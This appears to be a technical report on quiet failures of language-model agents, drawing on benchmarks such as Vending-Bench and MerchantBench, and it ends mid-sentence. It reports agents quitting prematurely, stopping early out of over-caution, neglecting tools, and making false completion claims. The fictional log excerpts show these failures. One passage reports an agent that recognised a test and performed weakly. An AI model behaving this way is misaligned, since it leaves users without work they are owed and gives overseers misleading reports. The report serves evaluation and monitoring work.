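# Quiet failures of language-model agents: idling, tool neglect, loops and premature quitting

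## How an agent run works and what counts as a quiet failure

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as sending an email or clicking a button, sees the result, and chooses again until the run ends. People use agents for work that takes many steps, like writing software or filling in web forms. Some agent failures are loud, meaning that the agent announces a crisis, accuses somebody or takes a drastic step, and anyone glancing at the record notices. A quiet failure is one in which the agent stops doing useful work or skips it, while its messages give no sign of alarm. The agent lets time pass, leaves a needed tool unused, repeats an action that has no effect, or ends the task before it is done.

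People who judge an agent usually work from the record of its run, which lists messages, actions and results. The record is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how the program running the agent works, because the same line can mark the end of a run under one program and an ordinary step under another.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineering post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the loop that runs the agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the program can execute, such as listing the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer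 prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

The model only produces text. It affects the world only when the surrounding program, called the harness (or the scaffold in older papers), recognises a tool call and carries it out. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reduces the harness to four parts that must all operate during the task: the loop, an interface to the tools, management of the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

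When a run goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model's choices or in the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The survey uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, but the word more commonly means the model running in its loop, including the harness.

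Every call and its output join the prompt, so it keeps growing and eventually reaches the limit of the context window. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one step, including its own output, and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Harnesses handle the limit differently. Codex compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items. The general-purpose agent in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by default ends the run when the window is full and logs the reason. AISI's documentation page for the agent, *ReAct Agent*, also describes options to compact the conversation or cut it by roughly 30%.

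When Inspect compacts a conversation, it keeps every message in the stored history but sends the model only the shortened version. A reviewer who sees an email at step 40 may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it at step 400, when compaction had already removed it from the model's input. This is still a failure of the agent as a whole, but it has a different cause.

### How a run ends

A run normally ends when the model signals that it has finished, but harnesses differ in what they count as that signal. In Codex, a message without a tool call ends the turn and hands control back to the user. Inspect's agent instead has a tool named submit, and the loop runs until the model calls it. AISI explains that models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then do not call it, so a harness that treats a message without a tool call as completion would end the run by accident. When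 a response contains no tool call, Inspect sends a continuation prompt, an automatic message that tells the model to proceed using its best judgement, or to call submit if it believes it has finished.

A response that reads "I will now run the tests" but contains no tool call ends the run in a Codex-style loop, and the record looks like premature quitting. In Inspect, the same response uses one step, after which the agent receives the continuation prompt and may well carry on. Any comparison of how often two agents quit early therefore has to use the same harness for both, because otherwise the result reflects differences between the harnesses.

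An agent can also conclude that it cannot do the task and give up. This often looks like finishing, because the agent ends the run in the same way, with a final message or a call to the submit tool. A reviewer has to read the text and check the state of the task to tell giving up from finishing.

A run can also end when it reaches its step budget, the largest number of actions or messages the harness allows, or when it meets another stopping rule the designers wrote. In *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business, Backlund and Petersson (2025) capped runs at 2,000 messages and stopped them early if the agent failed to pay its daily fee for ten consecutive days. Some developers leave budgets out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no firm bound. The scanner flagged 74 suspected loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, spread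 over 47 projects. In one pattern, the program keeps asking the model for a plan until the answer has the right format, with no limit on the attempts. The 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but the real share may be higher because the scanner could only find loops in the patterns it models.

### The four quiet failures

Idling, tool neglect, action loops and premature quitting each leave a different trace. The log excerpts are fictional.

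Idling means letting time or steps pass without useful action when useful action is available.

```
step 412  wait_for_next_day()  -> day 88, sold 0, machine empty, storage 140 units
step 413  wait_for_next_day()  -> day 89, sold 0, machine empty, storage 140 units
```

Waiting counts as idling if a reviewer can name something useful that the agent could have done at that step. Here it could have moved stock from storage into the machine. If the storage were empty too, and a delivery were due on day 90, the same two lines would show sensible waiting. Idling differs from an action loop in that the action works, as it did here when the agent asked for the next day and the day advanced.

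Tool neglect means failing to use a tool that is available and needed, and it includes writing about a call without making it.

```
step 57   text: "I will email the supplier to reorder cola."    tool calls: none
step 58   text: "After the reorder I will restock the machine." tool calls: none
```

An evaluator can test for tool neglect by checking whether the harness executed the call that the task required, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. An agent can make fifty useful calls and still skip the required one, so normal-looking activity doesn't rule out neglect. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents follow prescribed procedures, two categories of missing calls made up 76% of all failed checks, and agents skipped mandated calls far more often than they made calls in the wrong order. Agents sometimes neglect a tool because they wrongly believe they don't have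 it. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) has a category for agents that make this mistake and then drop the subtask or ask the user for clarification.

An action loop means repeating the same or an equivalent action although it has no effect.

```
step 31   click(412, 220)  -> screen unchanged
step 32   click(412, 221)  -> screen unchanged
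```

An agent may be stuck in a loop if its new action is equivalent to the last one and the state did not change in between. Clicking "next page" twenty times on a twenty-page document is repetitive, but it makes progress because the page changes. The actions in the excerpt differ by one pixel, so a check for exact matches would miss that loop. How many repeats to tolerate is a judgement call, since one retry after a slow page load is good practice.

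Premature quitting means ending a task before its conditions are met, by declaring it finished or by giving up.

```
step 18   enter_invoice(3)  -> ok, 3 of 12 invoices entered
step 19   submit("All invoices are in the system.")  -> run ended
```

Premature quitting also requires two facts to hold, that the agent's own act ended the run and that the task's conditions were not met at that moment. An agent cut off by its step budget at invoice three leaves the work unfinished but has not quit. The excerpt also contains a false completion claim, a statement that work is done when the record shows that it is not. An agent can quit without making one, as when it writes "I could not open the remaining invoices" and stops, and it can also make a false claim halfway through and keep working.

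An agent that gives up can look considerate. In three customer-service domains, the most common forbidden call in *MANTRA* was the transfer to a human, which agents used when the policy expected them to handle the request themselves. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) attributes a large cluster of early stops to over-caution, where models faced with an uncertain user waited for explicit clarification when they could have inferred what to do. A language model sorted those failures, so this explanation is less reliable than a count of calls. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models abandoned tasks after temporary tool errors, and that this was especially prominent in OpenAI's GPT-5.

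Published taxonomies classify these failures differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has "Step Loop" and "Premature Termination", plus "Termination Miss" for agents that keep acting after the task is complete. *Sentry* (2026) groups stopping too early and continuing too long as termination miscalibration. Continuing too long wastes money, but the useful work is already done, so it is not one of the four failures in this report. *Diagnosing with Insights* has no category for waiting, probably because most test tasks have no clock for the agent to advance and a test that lasts thirty clicks leaves little room for idling.

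One run can contain several of these failures. For example, an agent writes about an order without placing it, then waits two simulated weeks for the delivery. This is tool neglect followed by idling. It is better to label stretches of the record than the whole run, because a single label would hide which failure came first.

### Two senses of "quiet"

People use "quiet" both for an agent that writes nothing alarming and for a monitoring system that raises no error. Either can happen without the other, and the definition of a quiet failure above concerns only the agent's messages.

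The system can flag a run as failed even when the agent's messages show no distress. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, sorts failed runs into five categories, one of which is reaching the step limit. An agent that keeps clicking a dead button until it runs out of steps falls into this category, and a harness can record the failure without reading the agent's messages. This was the largest category for the smallest models, reaching 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures.

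The reverse case is alarming text with no error behind it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in one production agent system. Its main concern is a confident, grammatical report, delivered on schedule, about a crisis that does not exist, from a pipeline in which every component worked. The system's automatic checks missed such a report because they looked for broken components and there weren't any. Thousands of tests and hundreds of these checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they blocked 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. These figures come from a single system and may not apply to others.

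Failures are hardest for a reviewer to spot when they produce neither errors nor worrying language. In Vending-Bench, a failing Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent emails about imminent business collapse, but OpenAI's o3-mini had stretches in which it only waited for the next day. The call that advances the day always succeeds, so neither a monitor that counts errors nor one that scans for worrying language would flag these stretches.

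### The 2023 list

None of these behaviours is a recent discovery. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each of them twelve tasks. The researchers ended a run under any of four conditions:

1. The agent completed the task.
2. The agent returned an answer or otherwise deemed the task complete, even if it had not done anything.
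3. The agent got stuck in a loop, repeating identical or nearly identical commands without a significant change in the context.
4. The agent concluded that it could not complete the task, or otherwise gave up.

The list contains no step budget. Human overseers monitored the runs, and spotting a loop was a matter of human judgement.

All four quiet failures appear in the outcomes. Of the 48 runs, eight have a one-line description that mentions a loop, and one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a loop more than half the time. Another run's description reads "Narrates steps without doing them", which is tool neglect. Several agents gave up after a setback, one of them after a single invalid command. One agent idled when it was asked how many valid votes were cast in Austria's 2022 presidential election. It did not scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait for the results, although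 they had been official since October 2022.

These rates are historical and describe models from the spring of 2023. Kinniment and colleagues also ran everything at temperature zero, so the model always picked its most probable continuation, and they warned that the loops might be sensitive to small changes in temperature.

The same kinds of failure have persisted as models have changed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, still lists too few tool calls, redundant calls, repeated attempts at calls that have already failed, and unproductive loops on long tasks. Chen and colleagues add half-finished tasks that the agent declares done. Albayaydh and colleagues also report real progress in choosing the right tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in narrowly scoped coding. Much of the evidence they gather dates from 2024 and 2025.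 It is good evidence that these behaviours persisted after the agents of 2023, but much weaker evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 show them.

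## Finding the point where a long run stops producing

A simulated business gives an agent a calendar, a daily bill and plenty of work, so a reviewer can look for the day the work stopped. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, is an early test of this kind. OpenAI's o3-mini scored among the best models on it, despite waiting for long stretches.

### How Vending-Bench works

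The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and pays $2 a day to operate it. It looks up products with a search engine and emails wholesalers to ask what they sell. To order, it sends an email naming the items, the delivery address and an account to charge. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies from web data about the real companies. Replies arrive the next day, and goods arrive a few days after the order. A sub-agent stands in for a person on site. On the main agent's instructions, it moves stock from storage into the machine, collects the cash and sets prices.

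Every tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. The agent can also call `wait_for_next_day` to skip to the next morning, when it learns what customers bought and whether new email has arrived. A formula calculates purchases by adjusting each product's normal sales volume for price, weekday, month, weather and the variety on offer. It caps the result at the stock in the machine, so an empty machine sells nothing.

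The model's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes in three databases. The run ends when it reaches 2,000 messages or the agent goes bankrupt. The score is the agent's net worth at that point, which is its cash plus the cash still in the machine and the wholesale value of the unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person do the task for five hours through a chat interface, with the same instructions and no prior knowledge of the test. The table shows the person's result and those of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

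| | Mean units sold | Mean net worth | Net worth in worst run | Share of run before sales stop | Days before sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,560 | $2,218 | $476 | 82.2% | 102 |
| o3-mini | 831 | $907 | $369 | 80.3% | 86 |
| Human (one run) | 344 | $844 | $844 | 100.0% | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 473 | $582 | $421 | 73.2% | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 | $373 | $264 | 12.9% | 8 |
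| GPT-4o | 258 | $335 | $266 | 50.3% | 65 |

Results varied greatly between runs. Sonnet, o3-mini and Haiku each had at least one run with no sales. The human's 100% means that the machine was still making sales when the five hours ended. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much a second would have differed.

### How second place hid the idling

On these figures, o3-mini looks like a solid performer. It came second among the models, beat the human on average, and increased its net worth in four of five runs, compared with three for Sonnet.

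Backlund and Petersson found that tool use fell over time for all the models, most sharply for o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Even in the run where it earned the most, o3-mini had periods when it only advanced the day, without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers. Around day 150 it barely used its tools for an extended stretch while its net worth dropped. Sonnet, in its best run, kept to one routine throughout. It checked its balance and recorded the results every day, and when stock ran low it emailed a supplier, had the sub-agent restock and asked what the sub-agent had done.

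Some of o3-mini's waiting may have been sensible, since a full machine needs no attention. The evidence for idling comes at the end of the run, when the agent clearly had work to do. Its net worth flattened and then declined because it kept paying the fee and sold nothing.

Mean net worth hides this partly because o3-mini sold well while it was still working. It averaged 831 units over 86 days of sales, or almost ten a day, against about five for the human. Dividing one average by another is crude, but the result suggests that strong early sales made up for the idle weeks.

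The other reason is that idling barely lowers net worth. Thirty idle days cost $60 in fees. Stock in storage keeps its full wholesale value, and the score doesn't count the sales the agent missed. An agent that earns $500 in its first two months and then does nothing for a month still looks far better than one that works steadily but buys badly.

### The stagnation point and its flaws

In their last two columns, Backlund and Petersson try to measure the stagnation point, the moment after which a run produces no more useful output. They count a model as stagnating when it stops selling items, and give that moment both in days and as a share of the simulated run.

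If a run lasts 200 days and the last sale falls on day 120, the stagnation point is 120/200, or 60%. It would still be 60% if the agent had also done nothing from day 40 to day 70, because it depends only on the last sale. The measure therefore detects an agent that stops for good but misses one that stops and starts, as o3-mini did. This probably explains why o3-mini's share is within two percentage points of Sonnet's, although Sonnet's best run was steady and o3-mini's had long idle periods.

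An actual Vending-Bench run shows how large the gap can be. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, declared at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later it was still producing nothing useful. After message 1,081 it worked out from the date of an old email that its goods had arrived, had the sub-agent restock, and made some sales. Those late sales push the stagnation point far back, even though the agent spent at least 800 of its messages in between without running the business. (Its messages were full of despair, so this was a loud failure, but the arithmetic would be the same for a quiet one.)

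Sales also lag behind the agent's actions, because a stocked machine keeps selling by itself. In one order email, Sonnet noted 46 cans of Red Bull left and average sales of six or seven a day. If it had stopped working then, the machine would have kept selling Red Bull for about a week. The last sale therefore tends to come some days after the last useful action, so a reviewer looking for what went wrong should start reading well before the stagnation point.

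The averages also need careful reading. At least one of Sonnet's five runs sold nothing. If that run counted as 0%, the mean could not exceed 80%, yet the published share is 82.2%. The most likely explanation is that the column divides the average number of days until sales stop by the average length of a run. Long runs then count for more than short ones, so a run that collapses in its third week barely lowers the figure. It would be better to publish the value for each run, which would show whether sales faded in all of them or never started in one.

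### What the message cap does to the calendar

Vending-Bench stops a run after 2,000 messages, regardless of the simulated date. An agent that uses 20 messages a day on orders, restocking and checks reaches the cap on day 100. One that only waits uses perhaps two a day (the call and its result), so it would not reach the cap until day 1,000, long after its money had run out. So the more an agent idles, the more days it covers. The longest run in the test was o3-mini's, at 222 days and about nine messages a day, but its length doesn't show that o3-mini kept working longer than other models.

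The cap also distorts the stagnation point. Suppose an agent works for 75 days at 20 messages a day, makes its last sale on day 75, and then uses its remaining 500 messages at five a day over the next 100 days. Its stagnation point is 43% when measured in days (75/175) but 75% when measured in messages (1,500/2,000). Both figures are correct, but the one in messages matters more to someone paying for the model's output, while the one in days matters more to the vending machine's owner.

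The error can also go the other way. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped using the correct format for tool calls and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. Only tool calls advance the clock, so these messages add almost no days, and a measure based on days leaves out about two thirds of the run.

Curves averaged over several runs can also mislead, because runs that end early drop out of the average. Backlund and Petersson observe that all models seem to cut their daily tool use sharply after about day 120. But with a cap of 2,000 messages, a run can only reach day 120 if it has averaged fewer than 17 messages a day, so the busiest runs have already ended by then. For Sonnet and o3-mini, Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline to the falling number of runs still going, though they treat o3-mini's long stretches of minimal tool use as more than an effect of runs ending. Individual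 runs are therefore much better evidence of idling than the average curve.

### A rolling count of useful actions

A reviewer can catch a gap in the middle of a run by counting useful actions over a moving window of days. For each day, the reviewer totals the useful actions in the window ending that day and flags the day if the total is zero.

In the 200-day example, say the agent does nothing useful from day 40 to day 70 inclusive, which is 31 days. The choice of window determines how soon the gap shows up:

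| Window | First flagged day | Flagged days in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 46 | 25 |
| 14 days | 53 | 18 |
| 30 days | 69 | 2 |

A window longer than 31 days would miss the gap, and one of two or three days would flag every ordinary wait for a delivery. A week is a reasonable compromise in Vending-Bench, where goods take a few days to arrive. A business with slower suppliers needs a longer window.

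The same count also marks the end better than the last sale does. Suppose the agent restocked for the last time on day 112 and the machine sold out on day 120. With a seven-day window, the flag starts on day 119 and remains for the rest of the run. The agent worked on days 1 to 39 and days 71 to 112, a total of 81 days or about 40% of the run, which is far less than the stagnation point of 60% suggests.

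The main difficulty is deciding which actions are useful, and counting tool calls is a poor substitute. Claude 3.5 Haiku used tools in a pattern similar to Sonnet's but sold only 23 units on average. In one run it emailed the same supplier every day with escalating legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. A count of emails would mark each of those days as active. Haiku's published figures imply that its runs lasted about 62 days on average, and an agent that did nothing for 62 days would end with $376, slightly more than Haiku's mean of $373.36.

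A stricter rule is to count only calls that changed something the task depends on. In a vending business, these are orders that a supplier accepted, stock moved into the machine, cash collected and prices changed. This leaves out research and notes. Without research, the first days of a run will look idle when they aren't. Notes are harder to judge, because Sonnet wrote a long summary into its notes every day and never retrieved it, but Backlund and Petersson think the writing may have helped it reason. These cases matter less if the reviewer treats a flag as a reason to read that part of the record, not as proof of idling. The reviewer should also run the count over messages as well as days, since an agent that has stopped calling tools may never reach the next day.

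### MerchantBench's measure of activity

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) already has a measure of this kind. The benchmark gives agents an online store to run for 365 simulated days, with products and demand taken from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The store holds no stock, and the supplier ships each item when a customer orders it. Orders can therefore keep coming in while the agent does nothing, so the date of the last sale would be even less informative about the agent than it is in Vending-Bench.

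The agent can act every 12 hours, which makes 60 decision windows in 30 days. For every 30-day period in the year, Shi and colleagues calculate the share of windows in which the agent made at least one tool call. They report the lowest share as the Sustained Window Rate, so an agent that made no calls for 31 days would score 0%, even if it was active for the rest of the year.

They ran eight models in two harnesses, three times each. ReAct is a minimal loop, and Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and stored skills. For comparison, three people without e-commerce experience and a simple program with fixed rules also ran the store. The table shows selected results.

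| Operator | Net assets (thousand RMB) | Sustained Window Rate | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 217.61 | 100.0% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.46 | 22.2% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.93 | 66.1% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.89 | 99.4% | 7,257 |
| Kimi K2.6, ReAct | 24.99 | 10.6% | 1,228 |
| Fixed rules | 24.48 | 100.0% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.66 | 11.1% | 815 |

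The best configuration, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of the human average, but here too the top-ranked agent was often inactive. In its quietest month it left almost four in five windows unused. The share of windows with a tool call fell from 62% in the first quarter of the year to 37% in the last. With the same model in ReAct, it fell from 68% to 23%.

Shi and colleagues traced some of these declines to specific mistakes. In one run in Hermes, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, although it still had feasible actions, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. In another, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the year as day 285. It stopped filling empty product slots with 83 days left, and noticed its mistake only when the simulation continued past that date. A rolling count would flag the first run within weeks. The second is harder to detect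 because an agent that neglects its empty slots can still make other calls.

The main weakness of the Sustained Window Rate is that it counts any tool call, so a low rate is good evidence that an agent has gone quiet, but a high rate shows only that it is making calls. The fixed-rules program scores 100% and ends up with less than half the assets of the best model. As Qwen3.7-Max became less active in ReAct, checks on suppliers grew from 14% to 34% of its remaining calls, so even its active windows showed less initiative. GPT-5.6 Sol made more money in Hermes than in ReAct with a third fewer calls. Across all 16 configurations, those with more tool calls tended to have higher assets, but with a lot of scatter.

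### The strongest models in late 2026

In November 2025 Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, and it now lists the original test as deprecated. The new version runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but suppliers may now try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

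The fixed year removes the worst effect of the message cap, because an agent can no longer gain days by waiting. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Unsold stock no longer counts, so an agent loses what it paid for any goods it leaves in storage. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and be out of business by about day 261, because a run ends after more than ten days of unpaid fees.

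These are the ten highest mean balances from Andon Labs' leaderboard and from its later post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as of 24 September 2026. Each mean covers five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
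| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,300 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,200 |

Andon Labs says the top models tend to use tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of declining performance, and are good at finding low prices. In early 2025, every model's tool use had fallen. But Andon Labs is describing only the best performers on a leaderboard with more than sixty entries. For models further down, a reviewer can't tell from the balance alone what went wrong. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, which could result from idling, bad purchases or both.

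Even models that stay active all year could earn much more. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the test by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. Nobody has earned $63,000 in a run, so the estimate is a weaker benchmark than the results of MerchantBench's human participants. Still, if the best models work all year and fall this far short, poor decisions must account for most of the gap.

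The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in November, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), that Claude Fable 5.2 had come 12th on Vending-Bench 2. Citing a post by Andon Labs, it describes an agent that recognised it was being tested and suspected a set-up when a supplier closed down. The agent bargained weakly and placed only orders too small for wholesale prices. An agent like this can be active every day of the year, so counting its actions would not reveal that its orders are too small.

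*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a similar test, provides the fullest public figures on how agents spend such a year. It had 18 models run online stores for 365 simulated days, five times each. The harness ends a run early if the model goes three turns without calling a tool, but all 90 runs either reached the end of the year or ended in bankruptcy. So none of these models stopped calling tools for long, unlike some models from early 2025.

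The number of calls still predicts little about the result. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and averaged 3,668 calls per run, but Claude Fable 5 came second with 1,469 and made more profit per call. The number of turns is even less informative, because a model can make several calls in one turn. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 made similar numbers of calls (1,023 and 1,087), but Opus 4.7 used 432 turns and Kimi K2.6 used 1,017. A reviewer who counted turns would judge Kimi K2.6 more than twice as active, although it finished the year with about a quarter of Opus 4.7's assets.

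Counting calls by type reveals more than counting the total. Fan and colleagues found that four routine jobs (shipping orders, advancing the day, withdrawing revenue and publishing stock) took up 71.8% of all calls, while changing prices took up 0.66%. Nine of the 18 models made fewer than three pricing calls a year on average, and left their prices alone while demand changed with the seasons. These agents look busy all year in a total count, even though they had nearly stopped making one of the decisions that their profit depended on.

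## Checking whether an agent still uses its tools

One form of tool neglect is failing to make a call that the task needs, such as a call to change prices in an online store. An agent may also describe a call without making it, or make the call and ignore the result.

| Form of neglect | Check in the record |
|---|---|
| Described call | Find responses that announce an action but contain no executed call, and count how many come in a row |
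| Missing call | List the calls that the task requires and look for each one among the executed calls |
| Ignored result | Compare what the tool returned with the agent's next relevant action or its answer |

A program can search any record for described calls. Missing calls and ignored results take more work to find, because the reviewer has to know what the task required.

The checks also depend on a complete record of tool calls. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of harness design decisions, Joshi (2026) recommends that every call shown on screen as started should later appear exactly once as finished, failed or not run. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell a call the agent never made from one the harness lost.

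### Calls that the agent only describes

The clearest example is o3-mini's worst run in Vending-Bench. Suppliers confirm an order with an expected arrival date, but the goods may arrive later that day, after the agent has started its morning. The trouble began when o3-mini assumed that goods still in transit had arrived. It then went looking for someone who could resolve the problem. Backlund and Petersson point out that it could have waited for the delivery email or checked the storage again later.

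After roughly 700 messages, o3-mini stopped making valid calls. At message 758 it wrote that it would now advance the simulation to the next day using the `wait_for_next_day` tool. Because this was ordinary text rather than a call in the required format, the harness executed nothing and sent its continuation prompt, "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The model wrote that it was advancing to the next day now, received the same prompt, and wrote the same sentence again. It made no working call in the last 1,300 or so messages before the run reached its limit of 2,000. About 650 of those messages were the model's replies, and the rest were continuation prompts.

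Only tool calls advance the simulated clock, so during all this the date probably didn't change and the agent paid no daily fee. Backlund and Petersson don't confirm this for the run, but the final score supports the inference. o3-mini finished with a net worth of $369.05, $130.95 less than it started with. If the $2 daily fees explain the whole loss, about 65 days passed. If each of the 650 responses had advanced the date by a day, the fees would have come to $1,300 and the agent would have gone bankrupt long before message 2,000.

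If the clock did stop, the breakdown protected the score, because each working call to `wait_for_next_day` would have cost $2 and there was no charge for describing the call. The run finished above GPT-4o's average of $335.

Grok 4, a model from xAI, had a partial version of the same problem. In August 2025 it joined the AI Village, where models use computers to pursue open-ended goals. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith reports that it struggled to write messages in the format needed to move the mouse, click and type, and that other people had also seen it invent its own call syntax. It left the project at the end of October because, according to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, it couldn't figure out the function calls.

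AI Digest's *Grok 4*, a page of statistics about the agent, lists 13,764 computer actions in 166 active hours. According to the summary on the same page, Grok 4 once spent a session trying to delete a single letter from an email's subject line, and its 17 attempts with the Backspace key all produced syntax errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. A check for long stretches without calls would miss this kind of failure, so a reviewer also needs to know what share of the attempted calls the harness rejected.

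The Village ran only one instance of Grok 4, with one accumulated memory, so that instance's record is weak evidence about the model in general. The problem doesn't seem to have persisted in xAI's later models. AI Digest describes Grok 4.5 copying another agent's verification program and running it successfully.

Malformed calls are also common among smaller models. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found them in about 32% of sampled cases where such models failed to start using a tool. Some calls used the wrong name, such as `database_query` for a tool called `db_query_tool`, and others had missing parameters or broken syntax. In the other main pattern, the model responded in ordinary prose without recognising that it needed a tool.

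### Calls that the agent never makes

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured how often 19 models skip a tool they need. The test has 750 questions that require a tool and 250 that don't, drawn from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Here are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
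| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the lowest skip rate of the 19 models, but it still skipped the tool on more than one in nine questions. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool on a fifth of the questions that needed one, even though it called a tool on almost every question that didn't.

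These rates don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Each task is a single question, so the test can't show whether a model would stop using its tools after hundreds of steps. The online-store test, in which none of 18 recent models went three turns in a row without a tool call, is better evidence on that.

Soni counts a skip whenever the harness executed no valid call, which combines cases where the model made no call with cases where it only described one. Telling them apart requires reading the answers. An older model, glm-4-9b, made no valid calls, but in several cases it attributed plausible figures to a tool it had never called. Soni left it out of the main ranking, along with mistral-7b, which also made no valid calls. The software that extracts calls from mistral-7b's text may have been partly at fault. A reviewer who finds no calls should therefore check the model's raw output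 before blaming the model.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long, multi-step tasks across many applications, reports that models don't always make full use of the resources they have unless the instructions explain how and when to use them. If their first attempt fails, they may not look for an indirect route using their other tools.

An agent can also use one of a pair of tools and neglect the other. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily notes on its sales, its stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never read them back. A combined count of reads and writes would make its record-keeping look careful, so a reviewer should count them separately.

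The unread notes were a failure only if Sonnet needed them. Sonnet could recover information that had dropped out of its context only by looking it up, but it still outscored every other model. The human participant used the notes more selectively, for supplier addresses and account numbers that would be needed again. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens and found no significant difference in how much it used its memory tools, so it did not make up for a shorter context by relying more on notes.

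### Results that the agent ignores

Soni tested whether models ignore tool results by planting values that contradict what a model is likely to remember. For example, a tool might return a share price that differs from the plausible one. If the answer contains the remembered price, the model called the tool but didn't use the result. Every model except two Llama models did this on fewer than 6% of the questions that required a tool.

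Ignored results are harder to label than skipped calls. A simple rule can check whether the answer contains the returned value, but it will wrongly flag a correct paraphrase. Soni therefore combined the rule with the verdicts of two language models and took the majority. The three agreed less about ignored results (0.53) than about skipped calls (0.78), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Most real records contain no planted values, so the reviewer has to compare each result with what the agent did next. This excerpt is fictional:

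```
step 88  check_storage()                      -> cola 140, crisps 60
step 89  email_supplier("Please send 100 cola") -> sent
```

The order isn't necessarily wrong, since the agent may expect a busy week. But if it places the same order whatever the stock level, it is probably ignoring the result. A single pair of steps is rarely enough to tell.

An agent can ignore its own notes in the same way. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, three times each, on running a simulated start-up for a year. The agent starts with $200,000, accepts contracts and assigns employees to them. About a third of the clients are hostile, and their jobs turn out to be far larger than advertised. The model sees only the last 20 turns, but it can write to a scratchpad, and the harness inserts these notes into the prompt on every turn. The agent therefore can't leave its notes unread, as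 Sonnet did in Vending-Bench, but it can still disregard them.

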